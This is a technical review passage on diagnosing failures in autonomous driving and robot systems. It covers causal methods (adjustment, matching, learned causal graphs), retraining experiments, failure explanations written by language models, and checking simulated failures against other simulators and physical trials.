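The 95.4 per cent score compares each answer with whichever correct explanation it matches best. This rule is lenient but sensible, because a failure can have more than one correct explanation. In one real failure, the lidar detector missed a cyclist next to a car, and a clustering module merged the cyclist and the car into one object. Correcting either one would have made the cyclist visible. For the set-up that combines camera and lidar, averaging over all the correct explanations lowers the score from 97 to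 65 per cent. An engineer can therefore rely on the higher figure to find one way to repair the system, but not to get a full list of faults.

The method also helped rule out object recognition as the cause when a simulated car stopped in front of an uphill ramp as if the ramp were an obstacle. The planner was also reading raw lidar points, without the filtering that perception applies. The Autoware developers confirmed the problem.

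Wang, Zhou and colleagues also tried the method on a real car. The car had failed to detect a pedestrian beside a parked car and, in another scene, a traffic cone. After they corrected the modules that the method identified as the causes, the car detected both. These are only two failures, and both resemble failures in the simulated set, but they show that engineers can replace a module's output outside a simulator if someone supplies the correct answer.

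### Changing a software setting

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) looks for a setting in the driving software that would have prevented an accident. It first searches for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the accident, such as moving or removing a vehicle. It then compares the messages between modules in the original and altered runs and picks the module that deviates first. Finally, it searches that module's settings for the smallest change that prevents the accident in the original scene. The new setting must leave the car's earlier path almost unchanged, so that the search can't prevent the accident by keeping the car parked.

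In one example, a car stopped suddenly in a roundabout behind a red truck. A network estimated the probability that the car should brake for a red light or a hazard, and the truck raised this estimate from nearly zero to about 0.2. The software braked whenever the estimate exceeded 0.1. Either removing the truck or raising the threshold to 0.5 prevented the stop. Raising the speed limit in the software made no difference.

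Feng and colleagues tested 144 simulated accidents of 12 types and found a responsible setting for 10 of the types. In one of the other two types, the car was hit from the side or behind while standing still, and in the other it had no possible route to its destination. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and choosing a module first cut the number to search by about 86 per cent on average. Without this step, the search found no responsible setting within 12 hours.

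A setting that prevents an accident may not be its underlying cause. The threshold determined how the car reacted to the network's mistake, but the network still confused a red truck with a red light. In another type of accident, the car stopped for a traffic light meant for a different road, and the tool prevented this by raising the same threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. A car with such a high threshold might ignore red lights it should obey. Feng and colleagues tested their changes on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs, and each change raised the success rate. But those runs resemble the accidents, so they are a poor test of how the car behaves at ordinary red lights.

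The tool can identify the red truck even if a single network drives the car from camera to steering wheel, but such an end-to-end system has no separate modules that could be at fault. Research on modular systems is also limited. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found only 15 papers on the subject from January 2015 to February 2025 and excluded end-to-end systems.

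### What retraining can show

Retraining can be used on any network, but it is imprecise because it can change every weight at once. If a tester explains a failure, retrains the network on images that match the explanation, and sees it improve, the explanation may still be wrong.

The misleading rule in the earlier driver-monitoring example added an irrelevant brightness condition to the two real ones, a large head turn and a high lamp. Training on images that satisfy this rule would probably improve the network's handling of large head turns and high lamps, and that improvement would seem to confirm the whole rule.

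The same caution applies to SEDE, the method that turns failing photographs into rules about simulator settings. Retraining on images generated from its rules raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points over the original network. That gain combines the effects of further training, additional simulated images and the rules' choice of images. To isolate the effect of the rules, the tester needs a baseline network given the same training on an equal number of random images from the same simulator. If the network retrained with SEDE beat that baseline, this would show that the rules select useful images, but not that every condition in the rules causes failures.

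*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that retraining a robot arm for some conditions also improved its performance in others. The team's tool, RoboART, uses edited photographs to predict which conditions will make a robot arm fail. For an arm that grasps objects, it predicted the worst performance under blue lighting, with a blue table background and at a different table height. The team recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of these conditions and trained the network further on a mixture of old and new data. Success rates rose by a factor of 2 to 7 in the three conditions, and by a factor of 2 to 5 under other lighting and background colours, for which the team had collected no new data. They also rose in normal conditions.

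The multiples are rough because some starting rates were very low. At the changed table height, the original network succeeded about 10 per cent of the time. If that figure came from two successes in 20 trials, it would be compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 32 per cent.

The gains suggest that the predicted conditions are useful ones for collecting training data. They are weaker evidence about why the arm failed. If the network relied too much on colour, training under blue light could well help under red light too. But the improvement in normal conditions suggests that part of the gain came from something more general, such as extra practice or more varied data. Majumdar and colleagues mainly compare the retrained network with the original, and this comparison cannot separate these explanations.

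Three control groups would help, each starting from the same network and receiving the same number of further training steps:

- One gets no new data, to measure the effect of training for longer.
- One gets 300 new demonstrations in normal conditions, to measure the effect of more data.
- One gets 300 demonstrations in varied conditions that RoboART predicted to be harmless, to measure the effect of variety.

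If the network trained on the predicted worst conditions still improved most, RoboART's predictions would have contributed to the improvement. To test a particular cause, the tester needs training sets that differ only in that cause. For TaxiNet, these could be two sets of clear-afternoon images with the same positions and times, one with shadows and one without. If TaxiNet failed because it had trained on too few images with shadows, the set with shadows should help much more on ordinary afternoons. The tester should repeat each training run several times, because networks trained on the same images can behave differently.

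Fremont and colleagues made such a comparison for failure-targeted data. They started with the version of TaxiNet trained on random scenes, which met the requirement in 82 per cent of runs. They then enlarged its training set by 20 per cent in three different ways and trained it further.

| Extra images | Runs that met the requirement |
|---|---|
| More random scenes | 85% |
| Scenes resembling the failures found by a search | 82% |
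| Scenes at the runway crossing | 73% |

Adding more random scenes worked better than adding failure-targeted images. Without the random-scene group, the 82 per cent for failure-targeted images might have looked like a success compared with the original system's 55 per cent. The aircraft clearly veered off at the crossing, so the poor result for the crossing images doesn't show that the crossing was harmless. The percentages cover the whole runway, and the extra crossing images may have made the network worse everywhere else.

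## Causal conclusions from runs already recorded

Retraining a network and replacing its components both require new runs, which are slow. In *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues, 2024), each simulated drive took about nine minutes, so 1,000 drives would take more than six days on one machine. A tester who already has 1,000 recorded drives can try to answer a causal question from those instead. But nobody chose the settings for those drives at random to answer that question, so the tester has to correct for other differences between the runs and assume that the correction leaves out nothing important.

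### The adjustment formula

Giamattei and colleagues give the example of a road type that affects both a car's target speed and how well it keeps to its lane. An invented log of 1,000 drives shows what can go wrong:

| Road | Speed | Runs | Runs that left the lane | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Fast | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Straight | Slow | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Curved | Fast | 50 | 20 | 40% |
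| Curved | Slow | 350 | 105 | 30% |

Fast runs failed more often than slow runs on each type of road. Driving fast looks safer overall, with a failure rate of 12.7 per cent against 24.2 per cent for slow runs, because most of the slow runs took place on curved roads.

The adjustment formula corrects for this. For a suspected cause X, an outcome Y and a confounder Z, it is

P(Y | do(X = *x*)) = Σ over *z* of P(Y | X = *x*, Z = *z*) × P(Z = *z*)

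where do(X = *x*) means that the tester sets X to *x*. The formula takes the failure rate on each type of road and weights it by how common that road is in the whole log. At high speed this gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 22 per cent, and at low speed 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 30 = 14.4 per cent. If road type is the only confounder, driving fast raises the failure rate by 7.6 percentage points.

The formula requires runs at every combination of speed and road, a condition called positivity. The scene script that copies the lamp angle into the background brightness violates this condition. All runs at a given lamp angle have the same brightness, so there are no runs to compare, and more runs from the same script would not help.

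### Choosing what to adjust for

To decide which variables belong in the formula, a tester can draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Leaving out an arrow is a strong claim, because it means there is no direct effect at all. The tester then looks for backdoor paths, which connect the suspected cause to the outcome and begin with an arrow *into* the suspected cause. In the example, the backdoor path runs from speed back to road type and on to lane keeping, and adjusting for road type blocks it.

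Adjusting for more variables can make a causal estimate worse. Suppose fog causes collisions by shortening the distance at which a network detects pedestrians. A tester who compares only foggy and clear runs with the same detection distance removes the effect the comparison was meant to measure.

Adjusting for a common *effect* of two variables can create a link between them. Suppose it rains on 20 per cent of drives, the network makes an error on 10 per cent whatever the weather, and the car brakes hard whenever either happens. If the car saves only the drives with hard braking, every saved dry drive contains an error but only 10 per cent of the saved rainy drives do, so rain seems to prevent errors. The archive of a guided search can contain misleading links for the same reason.

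### Matching similar pedestrians

With many confounders, most combinations of values occur only once or never, so the tester cannot compute a rate for each. The tester can instead compare each record with the most similar record from the other group. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, did this for a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. They had 24,424 records from CARLA, one for each pedestrian in an image. Each record's score was the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true outline of the pedestrian, divided by the number in either.

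The network scored lower on some of CARLA's pedestrian models (the digital figures that the simulator places in a scene) than on others. To find out whether the figure itself was responsible, the team compared two models at a time:

1. Start with the model that has fewer records.
2. For each of its records, find the nearest record of the other model. Nearness depends on five features: distance from the car, share of the body in view, number of pixels, area of the surrounding box, and the position of the box's left edge.
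3. Discard the pair if the records are more than 0.2 apart.
4. Average the difference in score over the remaining pairs.

The team rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the distance between records *a* and *b* as

d(*a*, *b*) = √( Σ (*a*_k − *b*_k)² )

where *k* runs over the features. If two pedestrians differ by 0.1 in visibility and 0.15 in distance from the car and are otherwise alike, they are 0.18 apart and the pair stays. If both differences are 0.15, they are 0.21 apart and the pair goes.

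The team compared the two weakest models, 9 and 23, with four strong ones.

| Strong model | Model 9: plain gap | Model 9: matched gap | Model 23: plain gap | Model 23: matched gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

Before matching, the two weak models, 9 and 23, looked about equally bad. Matching removed about two thirds of model 9's gap to model 8, but model 23's deficit grew. Pairing records at random left the gaps almost unchanged, so these changes came from the similarity of the matched records.

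Matching also divided the records of the strong models. Pedestrians of model 4 scored 0.412 on average if they resembled one of model 9, and 0.599 otherwise. The network therefore also did badly on model 4 in the circumstances where model 9 tended to appear. Gannamaneni and colleagues conclude that adding training images of model 9 would be an inefficient remedy, while adding images of model 23 could help. The network had trained on only half as many examples of model 23 as of model 26, the best-scoring model. That may explain its weakness on model 23, but only a retraining experiment could test this.

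### Where matching can go wrong

A threshold of 0.2 allows rather poor matches. Two pedestrians who are otherwise alike can differ by nearly 20 percentage points in how much of the body is visible. The match on size is even looser. The team kept boxes of up to 100,000 pixels, so if the largest is near that limit, boxes of 500 and 5,000 pixels are only 0.045 apart. A tester should repeat the analysis with a stricter threshold and check how many pairs remain and whether the gap changes.

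Matching cannot correct for unrecorded attributes, and these records did not include lighting, pose or the contrast between clothing and background. If CARLA placed model 23 in the shade more often than other models, shade could produce the whole gap between matched records. The team tested how informative the recorded features were by pairing similar records regardless of pedestrian model. Compared with random pairing, matching on one feature reduced the spread of the score differences by at most 13 per cent. Adding features reduced it further, but by less each time, so much of the variation remained unexplained.

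Some of the matched features also depend on the pedestrian model, since a small figure covers fewer pixels than a large one at the same distance. If model 9 were a child, and the network failed because children look small, matching on pixel count would hide that effect. The matched gap measures a model's effect apart from its size. To measure the whole effect, the tester should match on distance and position but not on pixel count or box area.

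Another problem is that the team kept only pedestrians that the network had at least partly found, so the data would not show a tendency to miss some people altogether. Suppose a network scores 0.6 whenever it finds a pedestrian, and misses one pedestrian model 10 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. The true average scores, counting misses as zero, are 0.54 and 0.36, but both averages are 0.6 when the misses are left out.

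In a simulator, the most direct check is to replace model 9 with model 4 and render the same scenes again. Matching the old records can show which reruns are worth making.

### Labels for real photographs

Real photographs rarely come with a list of attributes to match on. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents the Systematic Weakness Detector, which creates the list automatically. Safety experts choose the dimensions, such as age, clothing colour or how much of a person is hidden. CLIP, the network trained on captioned images, then labels every image, and a search program called SliceLine looks for combinations of labels for which the vision model being tested has a high error rate.

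Wrong labels blur the differences between groups, so the team derived a correction. Let *e*₁ be the error rate among images with a certain label and *e*₀ the rate among the others. Let *a* be the share of labelled images that really have the attribute, and *b* the share of the others that really lack it. The corrected error rate for images that have the attribute is

*e* = [*b* *e*₁ − (1 − *a*) *e*₀] / (*a* + *b* − 1)

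With observed rates of 26 and 12 per cent, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.9, this gives (0.234 − 0.024)/0.7 = 30 per cent.

The formula assumes that labelling mistakes are unrelated to the tested network's mistakes. The team's experiments showed that this does not always hold. A dark or partly hidden figure, for example, could easily confuse both the labelling network and the tested one. The full formula has extra terms to account for this, but they require error rates that people would have to measure by checking labels.

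The correction makes the description of a weak group more accurate but does not remove confounding. If people in dark clothing appear mostly in night scenes, the detector may report dark clothing as a weakness even when low light alone causes the failures. The detector's labels could still be used as features in a matching analysis like the one in CARLA.

### Tests with a hand-drawn graph

Foster and colleagues drew a causal graph of CARLA from its documentation and their own knowledge, then tested three requirements on one set of recorded drives. One requirement was that a driving system should do equally well in any car. The team had two systems, both trained only in a Lincoln saloon, drive that car and a tiny BMW Isetta. CARLA's leaderboard multiplies a driving score by an infraction factor, which ranges from 1 for no infraction to 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. Switching to the BMW lowered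 this factor by about 0.11 for both systems.

The team then kept only half the data, using the Lincoln's drives from the first half of the route list and the BMW's from the second half. The estimates were −0.115 and −0.102, close to the originals. This is encouraging, but the split made the choice of car depend on the route. If the second half had contained harder routes, the BMW would have looked worse than it was. The graph had no link between car and route, so the team could not have detected this bias from it.

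Another driving system, which received exact positions from the simulator, did slightly better in the BMW. Foster and colleagues found that some routes started the car in a position that already broke a rule, for instance just in front of a red light, and that this happened less often to the BMW, which is shorter. The choice of car did causally affect the score, but through a flaw in the test routes.

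For the third requirement, the team had to deal with a hidden confounder. They wanted to know whether a newer version of CARLA takes longer to compute one second of driving. Heavy traffic makes a drive last longer in the simulation and also slows the computer, but CARLA does not log how much traffic there was. The team used an instrument, a variable that affects the suspected cause, affects the outcome only through that cause, and has no link to the hidden confounder. If the relationships are linear, then

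effect of X on Y = (effect of the instrument on Y) / (effect of the instrument on X)

They used route length as the instrumental variable. If an extra kilometre added 100 seconds of simulated driving and 450 seconds of computing, each simulated second would take 4.5 seconds to compute.

For one of the trained systems, this method gave 4.47 seconds in the old version of CARLA and 6.83 in the new one. To check these figures, the team changed the driving software to record traffic. Adjusting for traffic gave 4.52 and 6.68 seconds, and ignoring it gave the same values to two decimal places. Across all the comparisons, the median error was 0.31 seconds with the instrument and 0.001 with the unadjusted estimate. Traffic had hardly confounded the result, so the instrument mainly added error. For one of the four systems, it also changed the verdict from a pass to a failure. Without the extra records,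 though, a tester could not have known that the simpler estimate was better.

### Graphs learned from data

CART, a tool by Giamattei and colleagues, learns its graph from recorded runs instead. The learning algorithms check whether links between variables disappear when another variable is held fixed. If speed and lane violations are linked overall but not among runs on the same type of road, there is no reason to draw an arrow between them.

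This works only under the strong assumptions that the data include every common cause and that no effects cancel out. The network that fails whenever the lamp is on the side to which the head turns would break the second assumption, because an algorithm that starts by testing pairs of variables would find no link between failure and either the lamp or the head. The direction of an arrow may also stay unknown, because many data sets fit an arrow from A to B and one from B to A equally well.

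CART uses the graph to choose new tests:

1. Learn a graph from the recorded runs and fit an equation for each variable.
2. Take one of the most dangerous tests so far and pick one input to change.
3. Use the equations to predict the result for each possible value of that input.
4. Simulate only the most promising candidate, add the result to the data and start again.

Giamattei and colleagues tested CART on Pylot in CARLA, with 16 inputs and six requirements, in 20 two-hour sessions. CART found an average of 13.65 violations per session when it started from 100 recorded runs and 10.95 when it started from 39. The best existing tool, which uses ordinary surrogate models, found 9.45. The difference between that tool and CART with 39 runs could be due to chance.

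Some of the learned relationships are doubtful. The graph includes an arrow from road type to target speed, but the tester sets both, so the arrow probably reflects chance or how the tests were put together. Giamattei and colleagues list ten tests in which the car came too close to another vehicle. Nine had at least one of three two-wheeler settings on, and the team suggests that two-wheelers may trigger the fault. But if each setting is independently on in half of all tests, 87.5 per cent of tests would have at least one on, whether or not they fail.

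*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes Causal-Fuzzer, a tool that learns a separate graph for every run. It reduces each moment of a drive to 39 yes-or-no values. Of these, 32 record which areas around the car contain a vehicle, five record what the car is doing, and two record a collision and who caused it. The tool then favours runs whose graphs contain new combinations of arrows, and mostly changes the vehicles that seem to have the largest effects.

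The learning method behind these graphs assumes linear equations with continuous noise, which fits yes-or-no data badly. The graphs also cannot contain loops, although the car's actions change which areas are occupied a moment later. Tang and colleagues checked the estimated effects in 200 scenarios by adding a random variable as an extra common cause and by removing part of the data. The effects stayed largely stable, but a false effect produced by a real confounder would usually pass both checks too.

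### Does finding more failures validate the graph?

In the 2026 journal version of the study, Causal-Fuzzer found 96.5 violations on average, compared with 66.9 for the best existing tool. But a search can find many failures even with a wrong graph. Suppose a graph of the driver monitor has an arrow from head turn to failure but none from lamp angle. A search using this graph will choose head turns above 0.8 and draw the lamp angle at random. Half of its runs will fail, five times the rate under random draws, even though the graph lacks one of the two causes.

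In the 2025 version of the study, the complete tool found 98.4 violations on average. When the team replaced its choice of vehicles with random changes, the tool still found 52.6, more than the 42.4 found by the best existing tool in that version. Part of its advantage therefore did not depend on knowing which vehicles mattered. The rest may not depend on causal knowledge either, since the vehicles with large estimated effects tend to be close to the car. A search that favoured the nearest vehicles, or used a graph with its arrows shuffled, would be a better comparison.

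Accurate predictions are also weak evidence that a causal graph is correct. On new random tests, CART's predictions were off by about 5 per cent and the rival surrogate's by about 15 per cent, though the rival ranked the tests by danger slightly better. When the inputs are drawn independently at random, a model can predict well from correlations alone. Five graph-learning algorithms gave equally good predictions, so accuracy could not have shown which of their graphs was right.

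To test an arrow from an input to failure in a causal graph, the tester needs new runs that change only that input. If changing the brightness never changes the result, an arrow from brightness to failure is wrong, no matter how many failures the search has found.

Foster and colleagues point out that a learned graph represents the system as it is, bugs included. An engineer needs such a graph to explain failures, but judging whether the behaviour is correct requires a graph of how the system should work.

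### Explanations written by language models

Language models can read a recorded failure and explain it in words, without a graph or a formula. Two studies from November 2026 checked such explanations in different ways.

Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran new simulations in *Bug2Scenario*, starting from 30 failures of the Autoware driving system. For each failure, a language model read the scenario, the trace and the recorded violation, then described the supposed mechanism, such as a road user blocking the car's route. The model then proposed variations that kept this mechanism but changed details such as the weather or the position of a vehicle. Ordinary code turned each proposal into a scenario, and two doctoral students assessed from videos and traces whether the original mechanism had occurred again.

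Six language models each produced one variation per failure, 180 in all. The same models produced another 180 without the written mechanism.

| Result | With the mechanism | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 94 | 87 |
| Same mechanism, clearly | 65 (36.1%) | 53 (29.4%) |
| Same mechanism, clearly or partly | 99 (55.0%) | 80 (44.4%) |

A repeated violation is not enough, because many of the runs in the first row failed in a different way or left too little evidence. In one case the original failure was a collision, but the failure in the variation made without the mechanism was running a red light.

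The written mechanism seems to have helped only a little. The difference in clear cases could be due to chance (*p* = 0.104). The difference is statistically significant when partial cases are included (*p* = 0.011), but this test treats the 180 pairs as independent when they come from only 30 failures. For the nine failures that no model had clearly reproduced, the team gave one model the earlier results and let it try again. It reproduced three of the nine using another 132 variations.

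Cao and colleagues tested whether the mechanism would appear again when they tried to preserve it, so the 36.1 per cent is not the share of explanations that were correct. A variation based on a correct explanation can fail to run properly, and one based on a wrong explanation can keep the real cause by accident. They did not test whether the failure disappears when the mechanism is removed, which would take a counterfactual rerun without, for instance, the blocking road user.

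In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) studied incidents involving driverless mining trucks made by Volvo Autonomous Solutions. They could not rerun the incidents. For each one, an engineer typically has a brief fault report, a recording of several gigabytes and the source code. Several language-model agents analysed each incident separately with different methods, such as fault trees and repeated "why" questions. If the fault report suggested a cause, the system gave that suggestion to only one agent so that it could not influence the others. The system then merged and ranked the agents' explanations.

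The team tested this on 12 incidents that engineers had already fixed, using the code from before each fix. The top three explanations included the faulty file in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent using the same model. With 12 incidents, that difference could easily be due to chance. The median cost per incident was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single agent.

Finding the right file was easier than explaining the failure. One expert accepted at least one of the top three explanations in 9 cases and the other in only 4, although both knew the actual fix. In three cases the system found the right file but neither expert accepted its explanation. The known fix is also an imperfect standard, because it may leave the underlying cause in place. Raising the braking threshold did this for the car that reacted to a red truck.

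Hiding the reporter's suggestion had mixed results. In one incident the single agent followed a misleading suggestion, while in another only the agent that had seen the suggestion found a fully correct explanation. The ranking favours explanations that several agents reach separately, but all the agents work from the same summary of the recording. If the summary leaves out the relevant signal, they can agree on a wrong cause.

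## Checking the explanation in other simulators and in the physical world

Most of the evidence so far comes from single simulators, and even a randomised experiment in one simulator cannot show that a cause also produces failures in the physical world. The renderer might give shadows under a high lamp much harder edges than real shadows have, and those edges might cause the driver monitor's failures. A simulated car with too little grip might leave the road on bends that a real car could take.

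Testers check for such errors by repeating runs in other simulators and by staging some of them in the physical world.

### Failures that recur in other simulators

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested three lane-keeping networks in three driving simulators: BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity. They count a failure as valid only if it recurs in all three. Their tool, MultiSim, works as follows:

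1. A genetic search proposes roads made of five segments and runs each road in two of the simulators.
2. The search favours roads on which the car strays far from the lane centre in both simulators, and by a similar distance. It also favours roads unlike those it has already tried.
3. After the search, the tester groups the failing roads by number of turns and sharpest bend, and picks three at random from each group.
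4. The tester runs each of these roads five times in the third simulator. The failure is valid only if all five runs fail.

The team compared MultiSim with ordinary searches in one simulator, checking whether the failures those searches found recurred in the other two. On average, only 47 per cent did. The figure was 70 per cent for MultiSim and 65 per cent for an older method that searches in two simulators separately and merges the results.

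The gap between 47 and 70 per cent exaggerates the benefit of MultiSim. The failures it finds have already occurred in two simulators and need only one more confirmation, while a failure found in a single simulator needs two. The older method also starts from failures in two simulators, so its 65 per cent is the fairer comparison.

The averages also hide large differences between networks. When MultiSim searched in BeamNG and Donkey, 99 per cent of one network's failures were valid, but only about a quarter of another's were. Even the 99 per cent may be weak evidence, because the failures were checked in Udacity, where the car could not steer as sharply. The team suspects that this caused many of the failures that occurred only in Udacity. If a car easily leaves its lane in a simulator, almost any failure found elsewhere will recur there. To check for this, the tester can also take roads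 that passed in the other two simulators and run them in Udacity. If most of them fail, then a failure recurring in Udacity is little evidence that it is valid.

A test can fail in one simulator and pass in another even when failures have the same cause in both. The team trained a classifier to predict when the results would differ, and it predicted differences mostly for roads between the failing and passing regions. Suppose the driver monitor fails above a lamp angle of 0.5 in one simulator and above 0.55 in another. A failure at 0.52 in the first will not recur in the second, although a high lamp causes failures in both.

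### When simulators agree mostly on passes

SimFusion runs a scenario in a slow, detailed simulator only when a fast, crude one might give a different result. To train it, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator. The results agreed for 78.5 per cent of scenarios with the driving system Autoware Mini and for 62.3 per cent with another, FrenetiX.

Nearly all of this agreement came from scenarios that passed in both simulators; only 1.7 per cent of scenarios failed in both. Of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, about 7 per cent failed in both for Autoware Mini and about 4 per cent for FrenetiX.

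Two simulators can agree often just because failures are uncommon in each. For the pair with 78.5 per cent agreement, the published figures imply that 18 per cent of scenarios fail in one simulator and 7 per cent in the other. If those failures were unrelated, the two would still agree on 0.82 × 0.93 + 0.18 × 0.07 = 78 per cent of scenarios. For the pair with 62.3 per cent agreement, the same calculation gives 67 per cent. A failure in the fast simulator was therefore almost no help in predicting failure in the slow one.

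This can ruin a search. In a scenario where another vehicle cuts in front of the test car, six searches in the fast simulator ran about 600 tests each and found no test that also failed in CARLA, the slow simulator. In searches that used CARLA throughout, 40 per cent of tests failed.

SimFusion does much better but still misses failures, because it does not run a scenario in the slow simulator if the scenario passes in the fast one. When the team ran a sample of these skipped scenarios in the slow simulator, 20 per cent failed for an emergency-braking scenario and 16 per cent for FrenetiX. For all these figures, the team treated the slow simulator's results as correct and did not check them against real driving.

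### Shared flaws and rejected failures

Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence if they share parts. Donkey and Udacity both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body. In the MultiSim study, all three simulators also showed an asphalt road on green grass in sunny weather. If a network failed because the edge of the grass looked too clean, the failure would recur in all three simulators and perhaps never on a real road.

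Requiring simulators to agree can also discard real failures. The fast simulator for Autoware Mini gives the driving system the true positions of obstacles, so it cannot reproduce a failure that begins when lidar misses an obstacle. A tester who accepted only failures that occur in both simulators would reject all such failures.

Strict rules about repetition can also reject real weaknesses. Suppose a weakness makes the car fail in 90 per cent of runs in every simulator. The chance that five runs in a row fail is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If the rule requires five failures in a row in each of two further simulators, the chance of meeting it drops to 35 per cent.

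To test a cause in another simulator, the tester has to rerun both the failing scene and the passing scene it was compared with. For example, with a head turn of 0.9, the driver monitor fails at a lamp angle of 0.6 and passes at 0.3. A second simulator might draw strongly turned faces so badly that the monitor fails at both angles, so the lamp angle makes no difference there. A tester who reran only the failing scene would see the failure recur and mistake it for confirmation that the lamp angle was the cause.

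### Ranking, rate and cause

In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the safety of robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They built 200 simulated household tasks with safety rules, such as rules against spilling, tipping or doing steps in the wrong order, and applied the same rules to a physical robot arm. The simulated and real results partly agreed, and they conclude that simulation is a useful but imperfect guide to real safety problems.

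Partial agreement can mean several things, because a simulator can be right or wrong about each of these:

- Ranking: which policies or conditions are worse than others.
- Rate: how often failures happen.
- Cause: whether changing a given parameter changes the outcome in reality as it does in simulation.

Suppose three policies break a safety rule in 10, 20 and 30 per cent of real runs, and in 2, 4 and 6 per cent of simulated ones. The simulated rates rank the policies correctly and correlate perfectly with the real rates, but each is only a fifth of the real rate. A team could use them to choose the safest policy, but a team with a limit of 5 per cent would approve two policies that exceed it in real runs. Neither team would learn from these rates why the policies fail.

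A simulated violation rate can also be wrong because the robot does too little. Peng and colleagues tested a policy called π0.5, which engaged with an object in only 41 per cent of runs and broke a rule in 54 per cent of those, or about 22 per cent of all runs. After further training, it engaged in 84 per cent of runs and broke a rule in 21 per cent of those, or about 18 per cent of all runs. The overall rate fell only slightly, although the policy was much safer when it acted. If rendered objects confuse a policy so that it often does nothing, its violation rate in simulation will be too low.

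### Rebuilding simulated scenes in a room

Leclerc and colleagues checked 3DB, their tool for rendering objects under chosen conditions, against a real room they had a 3D model of. For each of several household objects, they picked five rendered scenes that an image classifier got right and five that it got wrong. For each scene, they placed the real object in the same position and orientation, matched the view with a phone app, and took a photograph.

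In 85 per cent of cases, the classifier was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Half of the renderings were failures, so unrelated results would have agreed only about half the time. The 85 per cent is therefore much stronger evidence than SimFusion's 78.5 per cent. Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as a hammer and a drill than for a bowl, a mug or a sandal. The scanning method tends to record reflections as part of an object's colour, so the team had to adjust the surfaces by hand.

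The experiment tested whether individual results carry over to reality. It did not measure a failure rate, because the team chose the scenes based on their results, and it did not test a cause, because the team did not vary one factor at a time. The mug's contents seemed to affect the classifier, but testing this physically would require photographs of the mug from the same viewpoint with coffee, water and milk in it.

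### Predicting real success rates from edited photographs

RoboART, the tool of Majumdar and colleagues that predicts which conditions will make a robot arm fail, does not simulate the arm's movements:

1. Take photographs from the start of normal runs that the arm's network did not train on.
2. For each new condition, have an image generator edit 100 of them according to a text instruction, such as a request for a blue table background. A second model rejects edits that do not match the instruction.
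3. Feed each edited photograph to the arm's network and record the network's internal representation of it. Measure the average distance to the most similar training photographs.
4. Flag the photograph as unusual if this distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that the share of *normal* photographs flagged equals the arm's normal failure rate, about 35 per cent.
5. Predict a success rate of 1 minus the share of edited photographs flagged.

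If the tool flags 80 of the 100 photographs for blue lighting, it predicts a success rate of 20 per cent.

The team tested the predictions for two networks under twelve changed conditions, in more than 500 trials on the real arm. The predicted success rates were off by 0.10 on average for the first network and 0.19 for the second. The rank correlations between predicted and real success across the conditions were 0.8 and 0.7. For the first network, the tool correctly predicted that a different table height would reduce success much more than a person standing close to the table. The height change cut real success from about 65 to 10 per cent, while the person made little difference.

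With about 20 trials per condition, chance would produce an average error of about 0.09 if the true success rate were 50 per cent, and less at any other rate. Chance could therefore explain most of the first network's error, but only about half of the second network's error of 0.19, which Majumdar and colleagues describe as roughly within the noise.

These trials tested both ranking and rate. They also provide evidence about causes, because the team changed one condition at a time on the real arm. If nothing else differed between sessions, moving the table caused the drop in success. But the trials do not explain why the arm failed, since an image can look unusual to the network for a reason unrelated to the failed grasp.

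The method can't account for changes that don't show in a photograph, such as a heavier object that looks the same. Edits that change the lighting leave the shadows unchanged, and edits to the two cameras' images may not match. Better images might not help much. When the team used real photographs of the changed conditions, the average errors were 0.20 and 0.21, though with only about 20 photographs per condition.

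### Video simulators that learn from recordings

A learned video simulator is a neural network that generates the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's movements. The policy chooses its next movements based on the generated images, so the test is a closed loop. A tester can change the scene by describing the change in words, without modeling the objects. This is less exact than setting a lamp angle to 0.6, which changes only the lamp and the light it casts. An instruction to add a red cloth may also change the light or move an object.

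In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's Veo video generator to a two-armed robot with four cameras. They tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, and people judged success from eight-second videos. More than 1,600 real trials showed that the simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. One possible reason is that it sometimes made an object appear out of nowhere while the robot was handling another.

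The team then edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and rebuilt the scenes with real props. For the best version, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar objects most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but with only four kinds of change, it could be due to chance. Like RoboART's trials, these tested the real effects of broad kinds of change.

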